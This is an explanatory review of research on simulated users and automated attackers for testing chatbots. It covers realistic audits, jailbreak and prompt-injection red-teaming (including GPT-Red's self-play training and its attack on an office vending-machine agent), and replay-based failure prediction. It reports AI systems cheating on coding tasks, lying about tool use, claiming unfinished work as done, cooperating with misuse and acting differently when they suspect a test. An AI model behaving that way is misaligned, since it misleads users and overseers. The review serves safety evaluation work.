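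Some differences between real and simulated users depended on the topic of conversation. People applying for jobs mostly asked the chatbot to write or edit something, while GPT-4o-mini playing the applicant asked how to do it. In the same conversations, UserLM-8b rarely mentioned the former clients and colleagues that real applicants talked about.

Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are, because simulated users cause less friction than real ones. This is plausible and fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that an AI agent did better with most prompted customers than with people. But Liu and colleagues compared only the users and didn't measure how well the chatbot performed with each.

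The conversations came from the non-toxic part of WildChat, so the figures describe ordinary users. A version for red teaming would need a comparable set of malicious conversations and some different categories, such as cover stories and reactions to refusals.

A simulator could closely match real users on all eight features and still behave differently. For example, it could complain as often as they do, but about the good answers.

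### An assistant unlike those in the training data

A simulator trained only on conversations with a helpful assistant may learn that users usually accept the second or third recommendation, but not that they accept it because it is good. Its behaviour will look right until the assistant changes. More tests with the same assistant can't reveal the problem, because a simulator that copies the pattern will behave the same way as one that responds to the quality of the recommendations.

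Meshi and colleagues designed their shopping study to tell the two apart. They randomly sent about 80% of the shopping tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a bad one that misread keywords, strayed off topic and used a deliberately weakened search. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference in behaviour was due to the assistant. Participants' own ratings of frustration were higher with the bad assistant than with the good one (0.16 versus 0.06), and their ratings of satisfaction were lower (0.23 versus 0.38).

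The researchers then built simulators using only conversations with the good assistant and had them shop with the bad one. They fine-tuned one simulator on those conversations and gave another the three most similar conversations as examples before each message. Both simulators became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, much as real shoppers had.

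A third simulator worked from written instructions alone, including advice to quit if it became too annoyed. It largely failed to adapt and remained unnaturally polite and patient, according to a blog post also called *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026).

This is good evidence that learning from real conversations can teach a simulator more than surface patterns. But the evidence covers only one kind of bad assistant, and a language model estimated the simulated shoppers' frustration. That model tended to exaggerate the difference between the two assistants when it judged real shoppers, so the size of the simulated reaction is uncertain. The same model judged all three simulators, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

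The discriminator almost always recognised even the simulators that reacted plausibly, so being easy to detect is a different fault from misrepresenting how users behave. Detectability matters more if the tester worries that the target will notice the test, while accurate behaviour matters more if the tester wants to know how people will respond to a new assistant.

A red-team version of this test could replace the bad assistant with a strict one. The tester would train a simulator on conversations with a target that seldom refuses, then see how it reacts to one that refuses often. A simulator that only copies its training conversations might keep making requests that suited the lenient target, whereas people might rephrase, complain or leave. The tester would also need to assign real people at random to the two targets, because logs from two existing chatbots would come from people who had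 chosen which one to use.

### Realistic messages in an unrealistic audit

Better messages don't necessarily make a whole test more realistic. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program showed this in an experiment with Petri, an automated auditor that tests a target model by simulating both the user and any software tools the model calls.

They first built generators that write the opening message of a conversation. They took opening messages from WildChat and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each one. They then trained base models to write each message from its description, using 20,000 examples for DeepSeek V3.1 Base and 200,000 for Llama 3.1 70B. They didn't train the third generator, Llama 3.1 405B, but put many examples in its prompt instead, a method called many-shot prompting.

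The researchers then paired generated messages with 100 real messages that had the same descriptions, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to pick the real one. It mistook messages from all three generators for real ones far more often than messages from Claude Haiku 4.5, even when Haiku's prompt also included many examples. This further supports starting from a base model, although Haiku differs from the generators in more than its training as an assistant.

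The trained generators followed the descriptions more closely than the many-shot generator did. All the generators became less realistic and less accurate when given descriptions of 45 coding requests, which are unlike most WildChat messages. The trained DeepSeek generator performed best on these and the many-shot generator performed poorly, though the sample was small.

For the audits, the researchers gave Petri the many-shot Llama generator as a tool. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could describe the message it wanted, receive several versions and send one to the target, Claude Sonnet 4. The audits tested for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The researchers ran ten audits of up to 30 turns for each of five scenarios.

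The researchers compared these audits with those from standard Petri, Petri plus a collection of real messages for inspiration, and Petri plus a realism filter. Anthropic developed the filter, a prompted model that monitors the auditor's behaviour at each turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judge, comparing each audit with 25 WildChat conversations in which the user was vulnerable or in an unusual situation.

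The generator raised the average win rate from 23% to 47% when the judge saw only the opening messages. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell simulated messages from real ones. The generator did not improve the win rate when the judge saw whole audits.

The judge's written reasoning suggests why. With the generator, it cited unrealistic user behaviour as a giveaway in 7% of cases, down from 21%. It still often cited a story that was too neat, with the user's problem escalating in an orderly way, or a subject that was harmful in a way that suggested a test. These may not be the judge's real reasons, but they are consistent with the result, since a tool for writing single messages does little about either problem.

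Trained simulators may be more promising than the headline result suggests, because the audits used the many-shot generator rather than either of the trained ones. All of that generator's examples were opening messages, so none showed how people respond to an answer or let a conversation wander. The auditor also decided what the user would do next. A simulator trained on whole conversations might produce less tidy stories if it had more control over what the user does.

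The figures have other limitations. They come from just fifty audits of one kind of behaviour, and the only judge was the model that Menon and Aranguri later found to strongly favour the second transcript. The simulated users were also vulnerable people rather than malicious ones.

The same researchers tried to train a generator against a discriminator, but the training never stabilized. Both models started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and were updated in turn after every batch. The researchers soon gave up because their other generators already seemed good enough and the messages didn't seem to be the main problem. UserLM-2.0 shows that a similar method can work, perhaps because its generator had already learned to imitate users and its discriminator was updated less often.

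### When the subject itself looks like a test

The judge was sometimes wrong to treat a harmful subject as a sign of a test. When it mistook a real WildChat conversation for the test, it often cited the harmful subject as a reason but rarely mentioned a neat story or unrealistic behaviour. A neat story is therefore a better sign of a simulated conversation than a harmful subject.

Kissane and colleagues found the same bias when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs in which both conversations were real. The model consistently rated harmful WildChat conversations as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, and conversations involving vulnerable users fell in between. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

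Because of this bias, a perfect copy of a malicious user would get a low win rate against ordinary conversations in a red-teaming study, just as a real malicious user would. A fair test therefore has to compare simulated attacks with real attacks. If a tester keeps revising an attacker to raise its win rate against ordinary users, the attacker may end up asking for less harmful things.

If a target mistakes real attacks for tests, it may respond to both in the same way, and a recognizable test would then be less misleading. There is little sign so far that targets make this mistake. When Kissane and colleagues sent the opening messages of harmful WildChat conversations to Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the models mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time. The true rate of suspicion could be higher, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

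Giving Petri real codebases, system prompts and tool descriptions helped when the task was believable. In coding audits that checked whether the target would cheat on a task, these materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a less believable scenario, where the target learns that it is about to be shut down and could prevent it, the win rate stayed near 0% even with these materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

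In the coding audits, the more realistic setting didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. A later study, *Improving audit realism with inference-time compute* (2026), had the target criticise each of the auditor's planned messages or actions and choose the most realistic version. This tripled the win rate for three of the four targets, though it stayed below 50%. The method also roughly halved how much the targets remarked on being tested.

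Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 behaved slightly worse in the more realistic audits, and Sonnet 4.6 in particular cooperated more with misuse. GPT-5.5 behaved slightly better, perhaps because its audits had become less harmful.

These win rates may overstate the method's benefit, because the model that chose the most realistic messages also judged the finished audits. The researchers report that early experiments with other judges also showed improvements. They also tried using a similar amount of computing to run longer audits with several attempts. For the two Claude models they tested, the worst attempt showed worse behaviour than the more realistic audits did, but even the most realistic attempt was much easier to recognise as a test.

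### Typing errors and adversarial guidance

Most testers have no trained simulator and have to choose among prompted ones. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) faced this choice when they built the test described in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The test measures whether chatbots help or harm their users, and covers 809 kinds of behaviour, such as encouraging a student to think independently or making the user dependent on the chatbot.

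Six assistants each played the user in ten scenarios. Five experts from the project rated the realism of the simulated users from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had produced them. Claude Sonnet 5 came first, at 0.42 standard deviations above the average, followed by Grok 4.3 at 0.04. The ratings compare the six models with each other, but without real conversations for comparison, they don't measure how closely Claude Sonnet 5 resembles a real user.

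The finished simulator instructed the simulated user to write briefly and reveal information gradually. It also used adversarial guidance, which gave the simulated user a hidden aim of making the target fail, and typing edits, in which a program changed capitals, punctuation and the occasional letter. When the researchers removed these features in turn, the target failed in almost the same share of conversations.

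| Feature | Effect on the failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial guidance | +3.9 points (35.9% to 39.8%) | −3.7 to +12.0 |
| Typing edits | −1.2 points | −4.2 to +1.4 |

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call both results inconclusive. Adversarial guidance could have raised the failure rate by as much as 12 points or lowered it slightly, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether it works. The interval for typing edits is much narrower, which makes a large effect unlikely. In a small follow-up, the target failed in 19 of 36 conversations with the edits and 18 of 36 without them.

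Adding typing errors to an assistant's messages therefore seems to have little effect on the failures this kind of test finds. Realistic writing may still matter, because the edits don't change the assistant's sentence structure, reasoning or patience. The failures also mostly concern the well-being of ordinary users, whereas a misspelled request for a forged permit might get past a safety filter that the correct spelling would trigger.

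Ten experts later rated 86 of the conversations. They found the simulated user somewhat or very realistic in 81% of them, but said it put significant or extreme pressure on the target in 71%. Each of those users may be believable, but real users probably push a chatbot that hard in fewer than 71% of conversations.

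## Trained, prompted and human attackers compared

Studies usually report only each attacker's success rate. A tester who wants to fix the target also needs to know how many different failures an attacker finds, and an attacker can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Counting failures instead of successes

Suppose a target has several distinct failures, and one attempt by a given attacker reveals failure k with probability pₖ. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them miss this failure is (1 − pₖ)ⁿ. The expected coverage, which is the average number of distinct failures found after n attempts, is therefore

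Σₖ [1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ].

Suppose a specialist attacker succeeds in 60% of attempts, but always through the same failure. A generalist reveals each of ten failures in 2% of attempts and never reveals two in the same attempt, so its success rate is 20%.

| Attempts | Failures found by the specialist | Failures found by the generalist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 3.32 |
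| 100 | 1.00 | 8.67 |

The specialist's success rate is three times the generalist's, but the generalist overtakes it in distinct failures found on the sixth attempt. After 100 attempts, the generalist has found about 8.7 distinct failures and the specialist has found one.

A tester can also combine the two attackers. If the specialist's failure is not among the generalist's ten, giving the specialist ten of the 100 attempts raises the expected total from 8.7 to 9.4. A narrow attacker is therefore worth running for a small share of the attempts. Mode collapse makes an attacker more like the specialist, because training raises one pₖ and lowers the others.

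Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker that remembers the target's refusals can do better than the formula predicts. An attacker that uses a single approach for a whole run will do worse, because its later attempts mostly repeat the earlier ones.

Many studies give the attacker a fixed list of harmful goals, allow several tries at each, and count the goals it achieves at least once. Their success rate is the coverage formula applied to goals instead of failures, divided by the number of goals. But the number of goals achieved can differ from the number of failures found. If a target will forge a parking permit, a sick note and a bank letter whenever the user mentions a film, an attacker can achieve three goals by exploiting one weakness. A target can also have several weaknesses that all lead to the same forged permit, and that goal is counted only once.

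### The same model before and after training

No published study seems to have trained an attacker on real malicious users' messages and compared the failures it finds with those found by a prompted copy of the same model. The nearest evidence comes from attackers trained to make their attacks succeed.

Two of these studies compare a trained attacker with the model it started from. This comparison matters because a stronger model may attack better without any training. In the NVIDIA experiment, training Qwen3-8B raised its success on new goals from about 21% to 29%. In the other study, Padmakumar and colleagues gave the untrained model the same detailed prompts as the trained one. They call this a strong baseline, and it probably is, since most testers would write a vaguer prompt.

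The gain on new goals looks even smaller when a tester can make many attempts. If every new goal had the average success rate, 20 tries would achieve a given goal 99.1% of the time before training and 99.9% after it. Coverage depends on whether training makes previously impossible goals achievable, which an average across goals can't show. Both versions scored zero on some new goals because the model that wrote the attack prompts had changed the goal so much that it no longer matched what the detection program checked for.

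Training made successful attacks slightly more alike on average, but the trained versions that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied attacks. Greater success therefore doesn't always mean less variety, at least when the tester supplies varied goals and disguises. Variety here refers to the attacks' meaning, not the weaknesses they exposed.

### GPT-Red against GPT-5.5

The other comparison is much larger. GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. Most of the work concerned prompt injection.

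A round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model to carry it out, and a harmful goal for the attacker.
2. It chooses one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result, an email or a file.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees how the defender responds, and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
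5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender fails in the intended way. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task.

The last condition keeps the defender from winning by refusing to do anything. As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

OpenAI built these environments from tasks it already used to train its models, including web browsing, email and calendar work, calls to other software, and programming. Some attacks were images. The training took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and the company calls it the largest published safety run of its kind.

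Attackers that faced only one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. In an early run, it trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks that had worked on each one against the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. OpenAI says that GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse, but it bases this on reading them rather than counting distinct failures.

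**Results against GPT-5.5 and people.** OpenAI tested GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 in scenarios from a 2025 public prompt-injection competition. It removed the human-written attacks and had each model write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best, and succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 at the same number of tests.

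This design separates the effect of testing drafts from the effect of training. An untrained model beat the human average when it could test its drafts, and training improved its results further. The comparison with people is less well controlled, because the human attacks were already written, while the models could adjust theirs to the target.

A second test had ten tasks in which the attacker tried to make a coding agent leak data. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same tools and could carry lessons from one task to the next. OpenAI plotted the number of successful attacks against the amount of text the attacker had generated, averaging three runs for each model. Both progressed at a similar pace on the easy tasks, then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. This is the best available evidence that training for success can widen coverage as well as raise the success rate,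 though the test had only ten tasks with one kind of goal.

GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider. The competition test couldn't have revealed this advantage, since it used fixed scenarios and compared only the attacks written for each.

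OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When it replayed the human-written attacks from the competition against the new model, all of them failed, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4%. GPT-Red may therefore have found the weaknesses that the human attacks exploited. But people had written those attacks for older models and could not revise them after they failed against GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also made other changes between the two model generations.

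OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack successfully rather than to resemble users. Its training included some jailbreak conversations, and for these a filter rejected attacks that did not look like plausible user conversations. A believable attack earns the full reward even if only one user in a million would write it, so the filter does not make the mix of attacks representative of real users.

The attacker also has resources that most malicious users lack. It can test drafts on the defender before choosing one, and it often sees the probability the defender assigned to each word of its reply. OpenAI says GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several messages. Its results are therefore weakest as evidence about a person trying to get harmful help from a chatbot over a conversation, which is the situation that matters most for simulated users.

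### People against automated attacks

Two years earlier, human attackers seemed to be far ahead. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had professional red-teamers try to get four defended models to comply with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on three of the models. The combined figure below counts a request as a success if any of the six automated attacks worked.

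| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | not tested | 0% (its developers' result) |

The difference is large, but the people could hold a whole conversation, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. Guo and colleagues' later attacker also did far better over several messages than with one, so conversation alone might account for most of the gap. The researchers who made the comparison suggest limiting people to one message in a future study.

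Some other differences favored the automated attacks and some favored the people. Two of the automated attacks could inspect the target's internal workings, which the people could not, but the people could adjust how random the target's answers were. The people were limited by time and the programs by number of steps, and an hour of expert work costs far more than an hour of computing. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior.

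The DERTA results also show how much coverage a tester loses by using only the best attack. The best of the six automated attacks achieved 84 of the 240 goals, while all six together achieved 164. The other five therefore added 80 goals, almost half of the combined total.

Results from automated attacks were also a poor predictor of which defence would withstand human attacks. CYGNET appeared stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against human ones, although its results against automated attacks came from a different experiment. Some kinds of harmful content, such as harassment and bullying, were harder to elicit with automated attacks than with human ones.

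These results don't show how malicious users behave. Most of the human attackers had already done pre-release testing on at least three leading models, and all were working through an assigned list. A criminal would probably care about one or two goals and could spend weeks on them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a stronger program, a search in which a language model repeatedly revised its attacks in response to feedback. More than 500 people took part through an online red-teaming competition. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people succeeded in every case.

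The human figure pools everyone's attempts, so it can be high even if each person rarely succeeds. If each of 500 people had only a 1% chance of breaking a defence, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one of them would break it. The result shows that a crowd can succeed where one program fails, but it doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the program. The crowd's result may still be more relevant to a developer, because a public chatbot also faces a crowd, and one successful user can share the method.

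Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences and argue that almost any defence looks good against a fixed set of old attacks. This is a reason to be cautious about GPT-5.6's perfect score against the competition's attacks.

### Automation in Crucible

Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode, lets anyone practise attacking language models through challenges such as extracting a secret or making a model misuse a connected tool. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

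Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Much of the difference comes from persistence, as it does in the coverage formula.

Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The rate was 76.9% for those who used only automation and 63.1% for those who combined it with manual work. Only 347 user-challenge pairs, about 5% of the total, involved automation.

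Here "automated" means that the user seems to have run a script, which might have used a language model to write attacks or worked through a list of passwords. The study therefore does not compare people with attacker models, especially since a person designed every script.

It doesn't show that automation caused the higher success rate either. People who write scripts are probably more skilled and more determined than those who try a puzzle for five minutes. The labels add to the problem, because Mulla and colleagues classified any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure, and someone who tried 5,000 times counted as automated. Two language models helped classify the less obvious sessions, but one found 580 automated sessions and the other found 881.

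Users who combined manual and automated attacks may have done worse than those who relied entirely on automation because they turned to scripts only after failing to solve a challenge by hand. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attackers were about five times as fast as successful automated ones. A sensible tester would have people find an approach and then use a program to try variations of it.

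Crucible has one clear advantage over the other studies because its results don't depend on a judge's opinion of whether a reply was harmful. A user proves success by submitting a code that the system can verify.

### What prompting alone can achieve

The six automated attacks in the 2024 study relied on much weaker models than those available a year later. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) prompted leading assistants to act as attackers without changing their weights. Each attacker planned an approach, talked with the target, and reviewed what had gone wrong before trying again. It kept its failed conversations in context and switched strategies when one didn't work.

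Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful attacker against GPT-4o. It achieved 97.5% of the 200 standard HarmBench goals, a rate the researchers say matches that of expert human red-teamers. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more resistant target, the best attacker was OpenAI's o3, which achieved 60.5%.

Matching people is impressive for a model with no attack training, but the test could barely distinguish a better attacker from one that achieved 195 of 200 goals. The attackers could also keep trying until they succeeded or ran out of strategies, so the 97.5% success rate is a poor guide to how often a single conversation works.

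The researchers tested the attackers both with strategies the attackers devised themselves and with strategies from experienced red-teamers. The human strategies helped most against the more resistant targets. In Crucible, too, people supplied the ideas and programs carried them out.

In early runs, Kritz and colleagues had the attacker judge its own success, but it counted too many attacks as successful. They therefore had GPT-4o judge the conversations during the attack and o3 make the final decision, using instructions that no attacker had seen.

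A broader study suggests why these prompted attackers did so well. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using four established attack methods, the first 50 HarmBench goals and up to 25 tries per goal. The attackers had no training in how to attack, but they were not purely prompted, because the researchers had first fine-tuned them to remove their refusals.

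They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, they modelled the success rate s as

log(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × gap,

where the gap is the attacker's ability minus the target's, and a and b are constants fitted for that target. Success therefore follows an S-shaped curve. If one step up in ability triples the attacker's odds, it raises a 5% success rate to about 14%, a 50% rate to 75%, and a 95% rate only to 98%.

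Attackers did well when they were at least as capable as the target, but their success fell quickly once the target was more capable. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their capability predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues take as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model against stronger attackers. Attackers' scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted their success better than their scores in science and mathematics, which fits the idea that jailbreaking is partly persuasion.

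The researchers also use their curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. This forecast is more speculative because they represent a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, but people learn from one another, work in groups and use AI tools. The crowd that beat every defence in Nasr and colleagues' comparison is hard to represent with one test score.

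Most importantly, a comparison of trained and prompted attackers has to use the same starting model for both. UserLM-8b has only 8 billion parameters and would probably lose to a prompted frontier model at almost any attack, but that would be better evidence of the difference in ability than of whether learning from real users helps. A fairer comparison would be with an assistant of the same size made from the same base model, although even that assistant has had training that UserLM-8b lacks.

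### Different goals, budgets and judges

The success rates in these studies can't go into one ranking, as the table makes plain.

| Study | Attackers | Goals | Budget | Judge | Success | What the success figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, prompted and success-trained | One set used in training, one new set | 1,000 familiar prompts and 29,400 new ones | Language model for familiar goals, detection programs for new ones | Familiar: 33.89% prompted, 85% trained. New: 20.87% and 29.35% | Successful attacks |
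| OpenAI, competition scenarios | GPT-Red, GPT-5.5, people | Prompt injections in fixed scenarios | One attack, or repeated tests on the target | Whether the target carried out the injected goal | GPT-Red highest; untested GPT-5.5 attacks about level with people | Successful attacks |
| OpenAI, data theft | GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 | 10 tasks | Text generated by the attacker | Whether the injection worked | Similar on easy tasks, GPT-Red ahead on hard ones | Tasks solved |
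| Li and colleagues | Professional red-teamers and six programs | 240 from HarmBench | Up to three people for 30 minutes each; default settings for programs | People and GPT-4o | People 51.7–87.9%, programs combined 8.3–68.3% | Goals achieved |
| Nasr and colleagues | Over 500 people and a search program | Selected scenarios | All participants' attempts pooled; repeated search | Automatic scoring with manual checks | People 100%, program 69% | Scenarios broken |
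| Mulla and colleagues | Users with and without scripts | 30 puzzles | Up to the user; 128 attempts on average | Verifiable code | 69.5% with scripts, 47.6% without | Puzzles solved |
| Kritz and colleagues | Prompted assistants | 200 from HarmBench | Repeated conversations with several strategies | GPT-4o, then o3 | 97.5% against GPT-4o | Goals achieved |
| Panfilov and colleagues | 22 models with refusals removed | 50 from HarmBench | Up to 25 tries per goal | HarmBench classifier | Depends on the gap in ability | Goals achieved |

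None of these success figures measures how many distinct weaknesses the target has. Some studies do describe the variety of the attacks. The Scale AI red-teamers, for instance, labelled each successful jailbreak with one of seven broad tactics. Several tactics worked against all four defences, which suggests that the defended models share weaknesses. But these labels, like the tactics counted in WildTeaming, describe what the attacker did, and two tactics may succeed because of the same gap in the target's training.

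Applying the coverage formula requires deciding when two successful attacks reveal the same failure. One practical test is to repair the target against one attack and see whether the other still works. *Active Attacks* (2025) uses a version of this test to compare attack methods rather than single attacks. The researchers collect 1,024 attack prompts from each method, fine-tune a separate copy of the target to refuse each set, and then attack each copy with prompts from the other methods.

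If a copy of the model repaired with attacker A's prompts also resists attacker B, but a copy repaired with B's prompts still fails against A, then A probably covers most of what B finds, and B misses some of what A finds. If each copy still fails against the other attacker, a tester should run both attackers. The test requires no agreed list of failures, but the copies must also answer harmless requests normally, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

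*Active Attacks* includes one attacker trained to imitate existing collections of harmful prompts and several trained with rewards. Adding an attacker trained on real malicious conversations and a prompted attacker built from the same base model would supply much of the missing comparison. Each attacker should contribute the same number of prompts, because one that contributes ten times as many may look broader simply from having more chances to reach rare failures.

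## Whether realistic simulated users predict failures in deployment

Simulated users can help developers estimate how often real users will cause a target model to fail, which even a complete list of its failures would not show. A simulated user is useful for this if it has predictive validity, meaning that the failure rates measured with it match the rates seen later with real people. This is different from passing as human, since a simulator can write convincingly but ask for the wrong things, or give roughly the right rates even though any detector would catch it. The only way to check predictive validity is to predict the failure rates, release the model and compare the predictions with the rates among real users.

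### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has done this without simulating users at all. The deployment study by Williams and colleagues replays conversations that people have already had:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking.
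4. Have a grader, GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions for each kind of failure, count the failures. The resulting rates are the prediction.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers measured each error by dividing the larger of the predicted and real rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5, so if a failure really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7.

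The main test covered 20 kinds of failure in GPT-5.4. The researchers revised their predictions after its release but before looking at the results. The table shows seven of the 20, in failures per 100,000 replies. The "difficult prompts" are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers used past releases to convert scores on these prompts into expected rates.

| Kind of failure | Previous model's real rate | Predicted from difficult prompts | Predicted by replay | GPT-5.4's real rate |
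|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forged parking permit would belong in the first row, which covers non-violent crime. On difficult prompts in that category, the previous model, GPT-5.2, failed 7.7% of the time, and GPT-5.4 never failed. The difficult prompts were misleading, because the failure rate in deployment hardly changed between the two models. Replay predicted the deployment rate almost exactly.

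Replay can produce realistic conversations and still predict failure rates badly. When asked to spot tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.1% of its replayed conversations and 5.4% of its real ones. But the real rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the system they used for the replay and the one that serves ChatGPT users.

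Replay also failed to beat the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was no better. The researchers point out that replay was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors replay, because a forecast of no change is always wrong about large changes, and a developer doesn't know in advance where those will be. Still, replay can warn developers of a change, which a forecast of no change can't do. It correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as its predecessor.

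The same grader counted failures before and after release, so any kind of harm it misses would be absent from both counts, and the two rates would still agree. The conversations also exclude Temporary Chats and users who did not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so they could easily leave out careful criminals.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outsiders have no access to these conversations, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also tested the method by replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

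*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of failure. For 95% of the predictions, the predicted rate was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to tell whether a new model fails twice as often as the old one. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65.

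This is better than one might expect, given that the conversations were two to three years old and came from volunteers. It is also encouraging for training simulators on WildChat, since WildChat users evidently provoke many of the same failures as current users. But the result is for real messages in their original order and proportions, and a simulator has to reproduce both.

Agreement was worst for six kinds of failure related to agents and technical work, such as lying about tools, promising to work in the background and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. That cannot be the typical difference, because they also report an average error of 3.6 for a group of eight kinds that includes all six. A few very large errors probably explain the figure of 37.

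WildChat's weakness is fairly clearly due to the kind of conversations it contains. About two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and a model has little opportunity to lie about a tool's output if nobody asks for anything that requires a tool. Calculator hacking was a partial exception, since WildChat conversations elicited it in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate.

OpenAI had more success with private records. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by the company's employees. They used another model to simulate the software tools, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict. When the simulating model had no extra information, a judge shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulating model had the original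 session, the code as it stood that day, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With this information, GPT-5.4's failure rates in replays of its own sessions were close to its real ones. No one has checked a comparable public collection of agent sessions against private records in this way.

### Users who cannot react

A replayed user sends the same messages whatever the new model says. Suppose a user asked an old model for a fake parking permit, was refused, and then said it was for a film. A new model might respond by offering a prop permit with "VOID" printed across it. A real user might accept and then ask for the word to be removed. The recorded conversation doesn't contain that request, because the old model never made the offer.

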